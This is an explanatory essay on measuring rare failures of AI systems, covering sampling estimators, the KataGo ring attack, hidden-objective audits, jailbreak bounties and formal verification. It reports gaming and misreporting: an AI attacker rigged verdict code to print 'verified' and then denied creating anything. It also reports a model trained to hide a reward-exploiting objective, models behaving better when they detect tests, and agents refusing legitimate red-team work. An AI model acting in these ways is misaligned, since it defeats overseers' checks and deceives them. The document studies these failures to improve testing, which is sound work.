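A tester who chooses inputs selectively can still estimate the failure rate in ordinary use with importance sampling, which corrects for the distortion in the sample. If ordinary use produces an input x with probability p(x) and the tester produces it with probability q(x), the tester weights each failure by p(x)/q(x).

Suppose a model sometimes fails when a prompt contains a certain word, which appears in one ordinary prompt in a million. The tester puts the word in half of 1,000 prompts, and the model fails on 150 of that half. Prompts with the word are 500,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts as 0.000002 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 150 × 0.000002/1,000, or 3 in 10 million. Random sampling would need several million prompts to find one such failure.

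The method works only if the tester's sample includes the inputs that matter. If a different word causes most of the failures and the tester almost never tries it, a single run will usually give an estimate that is far too low. The estimate is still right on average over many runs, because the rare run that includes the other word gives it an enormous weight.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested the idea on very small language models, with one to four layers. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish tokens, and asked how often a model would choose a particular next token. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true values, they ran each model on 2<sup>32</sup>, or 4.3 billion, inputs, but each estimation method could use only 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536.

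One version of importance sampling raised the probability of each input token according to how much it pushed the model toward the target. Another changed the input one token at a time, in a random walk that favoured promising inputs. The first did better on the smallest models and the second on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

Wu and Hilton also tested a method called activation extrapolation, which can estimate the probability of failure without finding any failures. Just before the network outputs a token, it computes a list of 512 numbers that determines which token it will be. The method records this list for many inputs, splits each list into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real lists into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce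 the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

Importance sampling was more accurate in their experiments, and both approaches beat random sampling. But in some cases only the second kind of reasoning could work. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did the work, gives an example in its summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. The example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with 2<sup>256</sup> possible outputs. It isn't feasible to find an input that produces a given output, but we can estimate the probability of that output as one in 2<sup>256</sup> by treating the function as random.

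*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) makes the ranking of the two approaches less certain. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because it never found an input that produced them. Such an estimate is like a red-teaming result with no failures, expressed as a probability. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, which may be the better error for safety purposes.

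Even the "true" values were imprecise at the lowest probabilities. An event with a probability of one in a billion turns up about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the estimate of its probability has a relative error of around 48%.

### Climbing toward a failure in steps

Parulekar and Liu's own method is a form of splitting, which replaces one very small probability with a product of larger ones. It needs a score for how close each result is to a failure. A tester might run 1,000 random inputs, keep the 100 with the highest scores, and make small changes to those until there are 1,000 inputs that all score at least as high as the worst of the 100. If the tester does this five times and a fifth of the final inputs fail, the estimated failure rate is (1/10)<sup>5</sup> × 1/5, or two in a million. This estimate uses six sets of 1,000 inputs, including the first random set.

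Like the search for aircraft collisions, this method depends on near misses, so it can't find a failure that has no near misses, such as a signature backdoor.

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the network's internal numbers instead of its text, so some of the "failures" it finds may not correspond to any possible input. Their evidence comes from the same tiny models, and they say the estimates are not certified bounds.

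Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use splitting on prompts, so they don't need access to a model's internals. They looked for replies that run far too long or repeat themselves in ten open models, and only for overlong replies in two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. As few as 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate. A random formula generates the prompts by picking tokens that lie near random points in another model's table of word meanings, and changing the formula changed the results substantially. The probabilities are useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but Eshra and colleagues say these probabilities don't estimate how often anything happens in real use.

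*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) aims to measure reliability at the level of one failure in 100,000, known as *five nines*. Its method learns where a model tends to fail and concentrates the sampling there. The paper reports a relative standard error of about 1% for models that fail between one time in 1,000 and one in 10,000. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, plain random sampling would need about 100 million tests for the same precision.

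### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The methods so far concern rare inputs, but chat systems usually draw their replies at random, so a failure can also be a rare reply to an ordinary input. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When each model gave its single most predictable reply, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

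Some of these may be mistakes by the judge, which Angell and colleagues acknowledge is fallible. If a judge checks 10,000 replies to each request and wrongly flags an average of one safe reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests even if every reply were safe.

To avoid sampling so many replies, they made an unsafe copy of each model by shifting its internal numbers in a direction associated with compliance. They sampled from a mixture of the unsafe copy and the original, then weighted each harmful reply by how much less likely the original was to give it. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 replies from the original model would contain no failure about 95% of the time. The method needs the model's weights, so outsiders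 can't use it on most commercial systems.

The estimates depended heavily on wording. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would answer harmfully was 5 in a trillion. For a paraphrase with no trick in it, the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000, or 300 million times as high. The first figure is too small to check by sampling, but even if it is wrong by a factor of 1,000, testing one wording of a question isn't enough.

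### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with the probability that each query produces a bad reply. A model assigns a probability to every possible reply, so they could directly calculate the chance of a specific harmful sentence, even when it was very small. They then looked at how the highest probability in a set of queries grows as the set gets larger.

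In their experiments, if P is the highest probability of a bad reply among n queries, −log P tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in 10<sup>8</sup> chance of a bad reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10<sup>4</sup> chance. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a one in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 a one in ten chance. A test of 1,000 queries, with one reply to each, would almost certainly find no bad replies.

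Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten riskiest queries in a test set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of set sizes, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

With only ten points, one unusual query can tilt the line. The experiments also extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work over that range, but nobody has checked. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model so that a small set of tasks gives a better forecast of its worst case. That would make the forecasts more trustworthy, though the worst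 case could still be bad.

### When an adversary picks the input

All these estimates are either averages over some distribution of inputs or replies, or forecasts for a given number of draws from one. An attacker who knows one failing input can use it every time, as a chess player can repeat a known winning line against a machine. If an attacker knew how to trigger one of the 5,000-year faults in IBM's software, that fault would be as dangerous to the customer under attack as a five-year fault.

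An average failure rate still limits how often the network can fail when use changes only a little. Suppose that no input is more than K times as likely under the new pattern of use as under the old one. Then each failing input adds at most K times as much to the failure rate as before, so the new rate is at most K times the old rate p. If p is below 0.1% and K is 10, the new failure rate is below 1%. If K is 1,000, the bound reaches 100% and rules nothing out. If ordinary users send a particular string once in a trillion prompts and an attacker sends it every time, K is a trillion.

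Attackers can also retry. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, an attacker who sends it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. Jones and colleagues assume that queries in deployment come from the same source as the test queries, and they do not consider attackers who adjust their queries to the model's replies.

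ARC has considered using probability to cover the worst case. The tester would choose a distribution wide enough to give every input the model might meet some chance of appearing, then try to show that the probability of catastrophe is extremely small. This might even catch a model that behaves well only when it believes it is being tested. But if all 10<sup>120</sup> prompts of 24 tokens are equally likely, a failure probability of 10<sup>−100</sup> still allows 10<sup>20</sup> failing prompts. To rule out every failure, the tester would have to show that the probability is below 10<sup>−120</sup>, which would take a proof rather than an estimate that treats parts of the network as independent.

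## What do selective searches miss?

Usually nobody knows what a search has missed until a different search finds it. For example, in 2022 researchers found a serious weakness in a Go program that had played millions of games against itself and that people had used for three years.

### A weak player that beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The program, KataGo, learned Go mainly by self-play and chooses its moves with a neural network and Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does in chess. In 2022 it was the strongest publicly available Go program.

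In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker started with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. A self-trained Go program normally looks ahead by assuming that its opponent chooses moves the way it does. The attacker instead ran KataGo's network, without access to its weights, to predict KataGo's replies. Minimax assumes the best reply, but this search could exploit a bad reply if KataGo was likely to make one. Because a beginner would lose almost every game to KataGo at full strength, the researchers started with early versions and moved to stronger ones as the attacker began to win.

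The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

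They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version searching 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which KataGo is probably much stronger than any human. The attacker still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour even on a powerful home computer.

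The attacker is bad at Go, and most amateurs can beat it. People can also learn its method. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, as an amateur player. Pelrine studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other leading programs.

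### Why self-play never tried it

In self-play, KataGo plays only against copies of itself, so both sides evaluate positions the same way. If both wrongly rate a ring of stones as safe, the copy that could capture the ring rates the attempt as a failure and plays elsewhere, so the game never reaches the capture that would correct the mistake. Shannon saw this danger in discarding moves that merely look bad, although here the discarding happened during training. His warning about repeated wins also applies, because KataGo doesn't learn from the games it loses to an attacker.

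More search helps only partly. The search uses the same network to choose which moves to examine and to estimate who is winning, so a blind spot can affect both. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently did not produce such a strategy.

KataGo's main developer, David Wu, gave a more detailed explanation in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, an early discussion of the human victories. To judge whether a group is in danger, a network has to estimate how many empty points surround it. It could do this by passing counts from each stone to its neighbours, a method that would work in more than 99.9% of positions. But in a ring, the counts can travel all the way round, so the network may count the same points twice. Wu was over 70% confident that the cause was something like this, combined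 with a shortage of examples.

Later evidence favors a shortage of examples over the type of network as the explanation. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained that rings are rare in self-play and come in a huge number of varieties. They differ in size, in how many empty points surround them, and in whether the stones inside can survive. Self-play covers ordinary fights fairly well, but what the network learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to rings.

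### Repairs that failed against new attackers

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new version of KataGo that searched only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of games against the repaired version when that version searched 4,096 positions a move. The attacker still used a ring, but in a slightly different way.

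In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was Wu's method, with another year of training and more kinds of position. The second was a nine-round arms race in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer to find out whether the older type of network was the cause of the vulnerability.

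| Program attacked | Attacker | Positions the program searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original ring attacker | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
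| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

After the nine rounds, KataGo beat every attacker from earlier rounds, usually losing a few games in a hundred. A tester who had only those attackers would have judged the repair a success. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move. The new attacker won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, so the repair did make attacks harder.

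The attack without a ring exposed a different weakness. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the rule. The exact form of the rule almost never matters in ordinary games, so training did little to teach the network when it does. This error is only two or three moves deep, and extra search corrects it more easily than the errors involving the ring.

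Tseng and colleagues found this attack by starting from an early version of the original attacker, to encourage exploration. Most of the attackers they trained found some version of the ring. Wu expects any one attacker to find one or two flaws, somewhat arbitrarily, and then exploit those without discovering the many others. Training rewards an attacker for winning, which does little to encourage a search for a second way to win.

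Scores against old attacks can therefore be misleading. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network mixing the two designs cut the original attack's estimated success from 70% to 24% in 24 recorded games. Its designers trained it on human games and didn't train a new attacker against it. Tseng and colleagues' pure transformer, which learned by self-play, almost always beat the original attacker but lost 78% of games to the retrained one.

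KataGo has since adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, describes stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. No published study seems to have trained a new attacker against these networks, so nobody knows how much of the weakness remains.

In July 2026, a human also beat KataGo in ordinary play. The top-ranked professional Shin Jin-seo won a match 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026). Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Shin planned to avoid fighting and hold territory, which is very different from the ring attack, so the match gives little information about whether KataGo is still vulnerable to that attack.

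### Looking for a flaw that someone planted

The Go attacks prove that self-play missed weaknesses in KataGo, but nobody can calculate a miss rate without knowing how many weaknesses KataGo has. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu could count the checkmates their chess program missed only because they knew how many there were. Researchers can do something similar with a language model by planting a flaw and asking people who don't know what it is to find it.

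In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective. They taught it that reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training, have certain errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it to exploit these errors. It learned to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, and to keep this objective secret.

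Four teams had three days to find the model's objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it. They searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and examined the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed.

With only four teams, the result is compatible with a true miss rate from about 1% to 81%. One failure also can't show that lack of access caused it. The task was easier than a real audit in some ways, since the teams knew there was something to find and the training data included documents describing the supposed errors. If a flaw develops by accident, the training data may not contain a description of it.

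Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI agent, which solved it in 13% of attempts. A second agent that combined the findings of many attempts solved it 42% of the time. If attempts failed independently, four would include at least one success 43% of the time. Repeating the search seems to help less than independent attempts would, either because the attempts miss the same things or because the second agent sometimes picks the wrong finding.

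*AuditBench*, published by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues in 2026, extends the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as excessive deference to the user or secret loyalty to a country. Asking the models about the behaviour doesn't reveal it. An investigating agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The agent found it more easily in models trained on documents describing it than in those trained on example conversations. Some tools that gave useful evidence when tested alone didn't help the agent, partly because it didn't use them well.

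All of these models had flaws that a determined auditor might find. The miss rates for these models don't apply to a backdoor hidden with cryptography, which an efficient tester can't find by sending prompts.

### The searcher and the time allowed

Anthropic's tests of one of its filters show how much a result can depend on who searches. The company offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting method that would get a model to answer every forbidden question on a list. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a later version to the public for about a week. 339 people spent around 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got past the filter on all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

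The later version refused far fewer harmless requests, so it may have been easier to break. The new participants may also have had better ideas. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but 3,000 hours without success wasn't enough to conclude that the general approach was unbreakable.

A selective search can also miss a weakness because it ends too soon. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. A one-hour test would have missed the second model's jailbreak. The extra hours are an improvement because they deter attackers with less skill or patience, but the second model still had the weakness.

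Automated searches vary too, as the wide range of failure rates in Zhang and colleagues' tests of Kimi K2.6 showed. Red-teaming reports therefore need to state who searched, what access and tools they had, and how long they spent.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 after testing couldn't rule out that their new models could help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards need testing too, since the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), warns that people can consistently get around the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities.

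### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave better when the conversation looks like a test. A red-teamer could then choose the right scenario, and the model could pass it but fail when a real user creates the same situation. A chess position, by contrast, stays the same when someone examines it, and KataGo plays by the same procedure whether its opponent is a customer or a researcher.

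The model is still a fixed function, so an identical input gives the same range of replies in a test as in use. But a test input may contain unrealistic details, such as an invented company, an oddly convenient temptation or a tool that returns implausible results, and the model can respond to them. The tester has then covered inputs that look like tests and missed similar but realistic ones.

Recent models can often distinguish tests from real use. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5.2 labelled almost all the traditional test transcripts as tests, but few of the real conversations. However, it was classifying finished transcripts, which is easier than recognising a test while taking it.

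That comparison doesn't measure whether suspicion changes behaviour. Anthropic tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 by suppressing internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios. The intervention may have had other effects too, but the result suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in those tests depended on recognising them.

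### More searches, or better access?

Defenders of selective testing can reply that selective searches also found most of these failures. KataGo's self-play missed the ring, but a search designed to exploit KataGo found it. Three of the four audit teams succeeded. On this view, testers should use more varied searches, give some of those searches access to the model's internals, and make tests harder to recognise. The Singapore Consensus lists similar priorities, including secure access for independent testers and evaluations that work even when a model can detect that it is being tested.

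There is a strong case for using a variety of attackers. Attackers that started from different points found different weaknesses in KataGo, and human and automated red-teamers find different failures in language models. Tseng and colleagues suggest training programs against a population of varied opponents, or finding ways to produce attackers with less computing. Computing was the main obstacle in their arms race, where training the attackers took 18 times as much of it as training the defender. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, but nobody has demonstrated this.

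Access to a network's internals has a more mixed record. In *AuditBench*, the investigating agent did best with tools that generated varied prompts for the target, and tools for reading the network's internal activity helped it less. Wang and colleagues examined KataGo's internals by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The network's activity diverged sharply in a few places in one layer. This helped locate the fault, but they already knew where to look because the attacker had found it by playing games.

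The reply is a good argument for keeping selective tests, since the ring would have gone undiscovered without them. But it provides no rule for when to stop testing. After nine rounds against KataGo, the next attacker still found a way to win, even though Go has exact rules, at most a few hundred legal moves per turn and an undisputed result. A language model has far more possible inputs, and its testers often disagree about what counts as a failure.

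## Can proofs and selective tests be combined into a case for safety?

Proofs and selective tests can be combined into a case for safety if the developer designs the system so that only a small part needs a proof. The developer can limit what reaches the model, put a simple program between the model and the outside world, or accept only answers whose correctness a program can check. The developer then uses selective tests on the parts that the proof leaves out.

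### Limiting what reaches the model

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, describes a language-model assistant inside clinical-research software. A layer around the model checks each input and can hold a list of the ones it allows. Suppose a stricter version of this assistant has no text box at all. The user picks one of 60 questions, one of 30 study types and one of eight languages from menus, so the model can receive only

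60 × 30 × 8 = 14,400

different prompts. An expert who takes two minutes to check each reply can get through all of them in 480 hours, or 12 working weeks.

Models usually draw their replies at random, so a user may not get the reply that passed the test. The developer can avoid this by storing the 14,400 approved replies and showing only those. The product is then a small version of Shannon's dictionary, which the model helped to write. If the model instead writes a new reply each time, the tester can only estimate a failure rate for each prompt.

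Small additions to the menu soon create too many possible inputs to test them all. Allowing one follow-up question from the same menus gives 207 million possible pairs of questions. Adding a text field of just 20 characters gives about 3.6 × 10<sup>39</sup> possible entries. The results also go out of date, and Zhou recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the prompt template or the documents it draws on change.

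### Proving something about a guard

If the developer can't restrict the inputs, they may still be able to control what the outputs can do. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes systems with a main controller, a monitor that watches it and a backup controller that can take over. The proof covers how the three behave together.

Take a warehouse robot that drives toward a wall while a neural network chooses its speed ten times a second. Let d be the distance to the wall in metres. Before passing on a command, the guard works out u, the highest speed in metres per second that the robot could reach during the next tenth of a second. The brakes can take off at least 2 metres per second every second, so stopping from speed u takes at most u<sup>2</sup>/4 metres. The guard allows the command only if

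d ≥ 0.1u + u<sup>2</sup>/4

and otherwise applies the brakes. At 2 metres per second, for example, the robot needs 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 metres.

If the guard allows a command, the robot covers at most 0.1u metres before the next command, which leaves at least u<sup>2</sup>/4 metres, enough to stop. If the guard refuses, the robot starts braking and still has the stopping room left by the previous check. So a robot that begins with room to stop always has room to stop. This holds for every possible output of the network, because the proof uses no facts about the network.

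It does use facts about the brakes, the distance sensor and the wall. Oil on the floor could weaken the braking, and a person could step in front of the robot, so selective tests should cover these cases. A robot that never moves would also satisfy the guard, so the developer still has to test whether the network does its job.

Guards for language models can be just as simple when they control actions instead of judging meaning. A program can check exactly whether the recipient of an email is on a list, but checking whether the email is misleading would require another model, which can be wrong. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* makes a similar distinction between instructions and permissions. It points out that a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, is only more text for the model to take into account. Telling a model not to reveal a record is therefore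 much weaker than denying it access.

### Answers that come with a proof

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check if they come with the right evidence. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build checkers for solvers, which are programs that work on logic problems such as 3-SAT. Security analysts use solvers to find out, for example, whether any attack on a protocol exists. Anyone can try an attack that a solver finds, but a report that no attack exists leaves nothing to try, so the solver has to write out its reasoning as a certificate.

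Suppose the solver claims that no choice of true and false for x and y satisfies all four of these clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate's first step is that x must be true, citing clauses 1 and 2. If x were false, clause 1 would require y to be true and clause 2 would require it to be false. The second step cites clauses 3 and 4, which together require y to be both true and false when x is true. A checker only follows the citations and doesn't search, so the checker itself can be simple enough to verify. But the certificates can be very long. The largest in Philipp's tests was 4.6 gigabytes.

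The agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A human reviewed only the specifications, which state what each checker must do. For most kinds of certificate, the agents wrote two checkers and used different tools to prove that neither can accept a false claim. One of those tools relies on a solver, so Philipp also ran the solver's 3,726 answers through the finished checkers, which accepted them all. Philipp also found defects in five existing solvers and three existing proof checkers.

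Philipp then tested the system by planting defects in it. The original plan was to have AI agents attack it freely, but their safety training made them refuse or stop, so Philipp used a fixed list of attacks.

| Planted defect | Number | Accepted before fixes | Accepted after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False proof | 5 | 0 | No fix needed |
| Error in translating a program into logic | 39 | 0 | No fix needed |
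| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden instruction to skip part of a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that can never fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Change to the code that reports the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The verified checkers rejected every false proof. All 14 defects that got through did so by way of the ordinary software and procedures around the checkers. One came from an AI attacker before Philipp halted that experiment. The attacker had altered the code that prints the verdict so that, with a certain setting, the program printed "verified" for a proof it had just rejected. In its final report, the attacker stated that it had created nothing. Philipp first locked the altered function, but two new variants got past that fix, so Philipp locked the whole file.

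The zeros in the last column come from rerunning the defects that prompted the fixes. Philipp acknowledges that they don't show that the system would stop the next variant. KataGo's repairs had the same problem, working against old attackers but failing against new ones.

The specifications also omit some requirements. The main theorem is that any claim the checker accepts is true. A checker that secretly rejects some valid proofs, or leaks its input, would still satisfy it. One of the faulty solvers produced valid proofs of a different problem from the one in its input. A person has to read the specification and notice what is missing.

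### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to AI systems that act in the world. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For the warehouse robot, the world model is the set of assumptions about distance and braking, and the specification is that the robot never hits the wall.

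"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Automated red-teaming that adapts to the system's responses is at level 4. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the tester can calculate how much of the system's behaviour is still uncovered. The paper argues that red-teaming alone can't provide such a guarantee, and points out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of testing.

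A proof of this kind is only as good as its world model. Suppose the proof covers n steps, and at each step the world model is wrong with probability at most ε. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the system will then meet the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

If the world model is wrong once in 1,000 steps, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only 37%. Raising the guarantee to 99% requires a world model that is wrong at most about once in 100,000 steps.

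### Whether anyone can specify the world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees will stay out of reach for the most serious threats, because proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. For example, engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but that didn't guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

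Dickson's main example is a proposal to prove that the risk from a DNA sequence stays below some limit. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Misinformation looks even harder to model, because the effect of a chatbot's answer depends on who reads it and where they repeat it. A buyer would also have to establish that the machine they received is the one the proof describes. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar objection about biology, and adds that verified software is welcome but doesn't replace work on AI safety.

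Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design systems that are possible to verify, so they don't have to verify whatever system they already have. His main aim is to protect infrastructure by closing security holes in software and hardware. An untrusted AI could submit designs with proofs attached, and a trusted program could check the proofs with little computation, much as Philipp's checkers do for solvers.

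Another commenter objected that Dickson was criticising a stronger claim about DNA than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. One of their examples is a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, which is a much narrower requirement than predicting how any sequence would affect a human body.

A third commenter distinguished proofs that a program is secure from proofs that it is harmless to everything else. A developer might prove that a program resists attack. But the developer would need a description of every database the program might contact to prove that it will never set off an unknown bug in someone else's database with a series of innocent-looking requests.

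Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. A world model can include uncertainty, and it can leave human behaviour open by requiring the specification to hold for a whole set of things people might do. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

The argument from dangerous plans is weak because a guarantee has to cover every route, while a planner needs to find only one that works and can choose one that runs through predictable parts of the world. Dickson's case is therefore strong against a general proof that an AI system does no harm, but much weaker against narrow guarantees about things like braking distances or email recipients.

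### What funded work had delivered by 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme that Dalrymple designed, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let powerful AI act only through verified channels. ARIA wrote at the time that success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper worked in a safety-critical domain.

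In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were likely to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for applications to physical systems. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely than before, and the programme had turned to cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

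The results so far are mostly groundwork, and none amounts to a guarantee for a deployed frontier model. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory projects, some finished and some still running, that aim to define languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs.

Verification of ordinary software has advanced faster. In HACMS, an earlier US programme, verified components withstood sustained red-teaming on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Such work used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that people had missed for years. These proofs cover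 conventional code, not neural networks, but guards and checkers are made of conventional code. ARIA's 2026 funding call pays some teams to build verified components and others to attack them.

### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* uses the example of a charity whose AI agent can read donor records, answer staff questions and send emails. Suppose the agent sends 200 emails a day, and the charity wants to claim that it rarely reveals confidential details and never sends them to a stranger. The case might look like this:

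| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't email anyone outside an approved list | A proof about the program that sends the mail | Whether the list is right, and whether information can get out some other way |
| In ordinary use, fewer than one email in 1,000 contains details its recipient shouldn't see | 3,000 randomly sampled emails with no leak | Deliberate attacks and changes in use |
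| Known tricks don't make the agent leak | Red-teaming, with the testers' time and access stated | Tricks nobody tried |
| Staff will notice if leaks begin | Monitoring, which the charity checks by planting fake leaks | Harm done before anyone notices |

The sample still doesn't rule out one leak every five days, but the proof ensures that any leaked email goes to an approved address. Together they support a claim that neither could support alone, though the charity has to decide whether that claim is good enough.

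Red-teaming also tests the assumptions behind the proof. If a tester gets the agent to put a donor's address in a calendar invitation to a stranger, the tester has shown that addresses can leak without going through the mail program. The charity's main claim is then false, even though the theorem about the mail program is still true.

Before multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards, someone would have to show that they fail independently, as with separately written aircraft software. Philipp warns that independence is a problem for the verified checkers, because almost all the agents that wrote and reviewed them used the same AI model.

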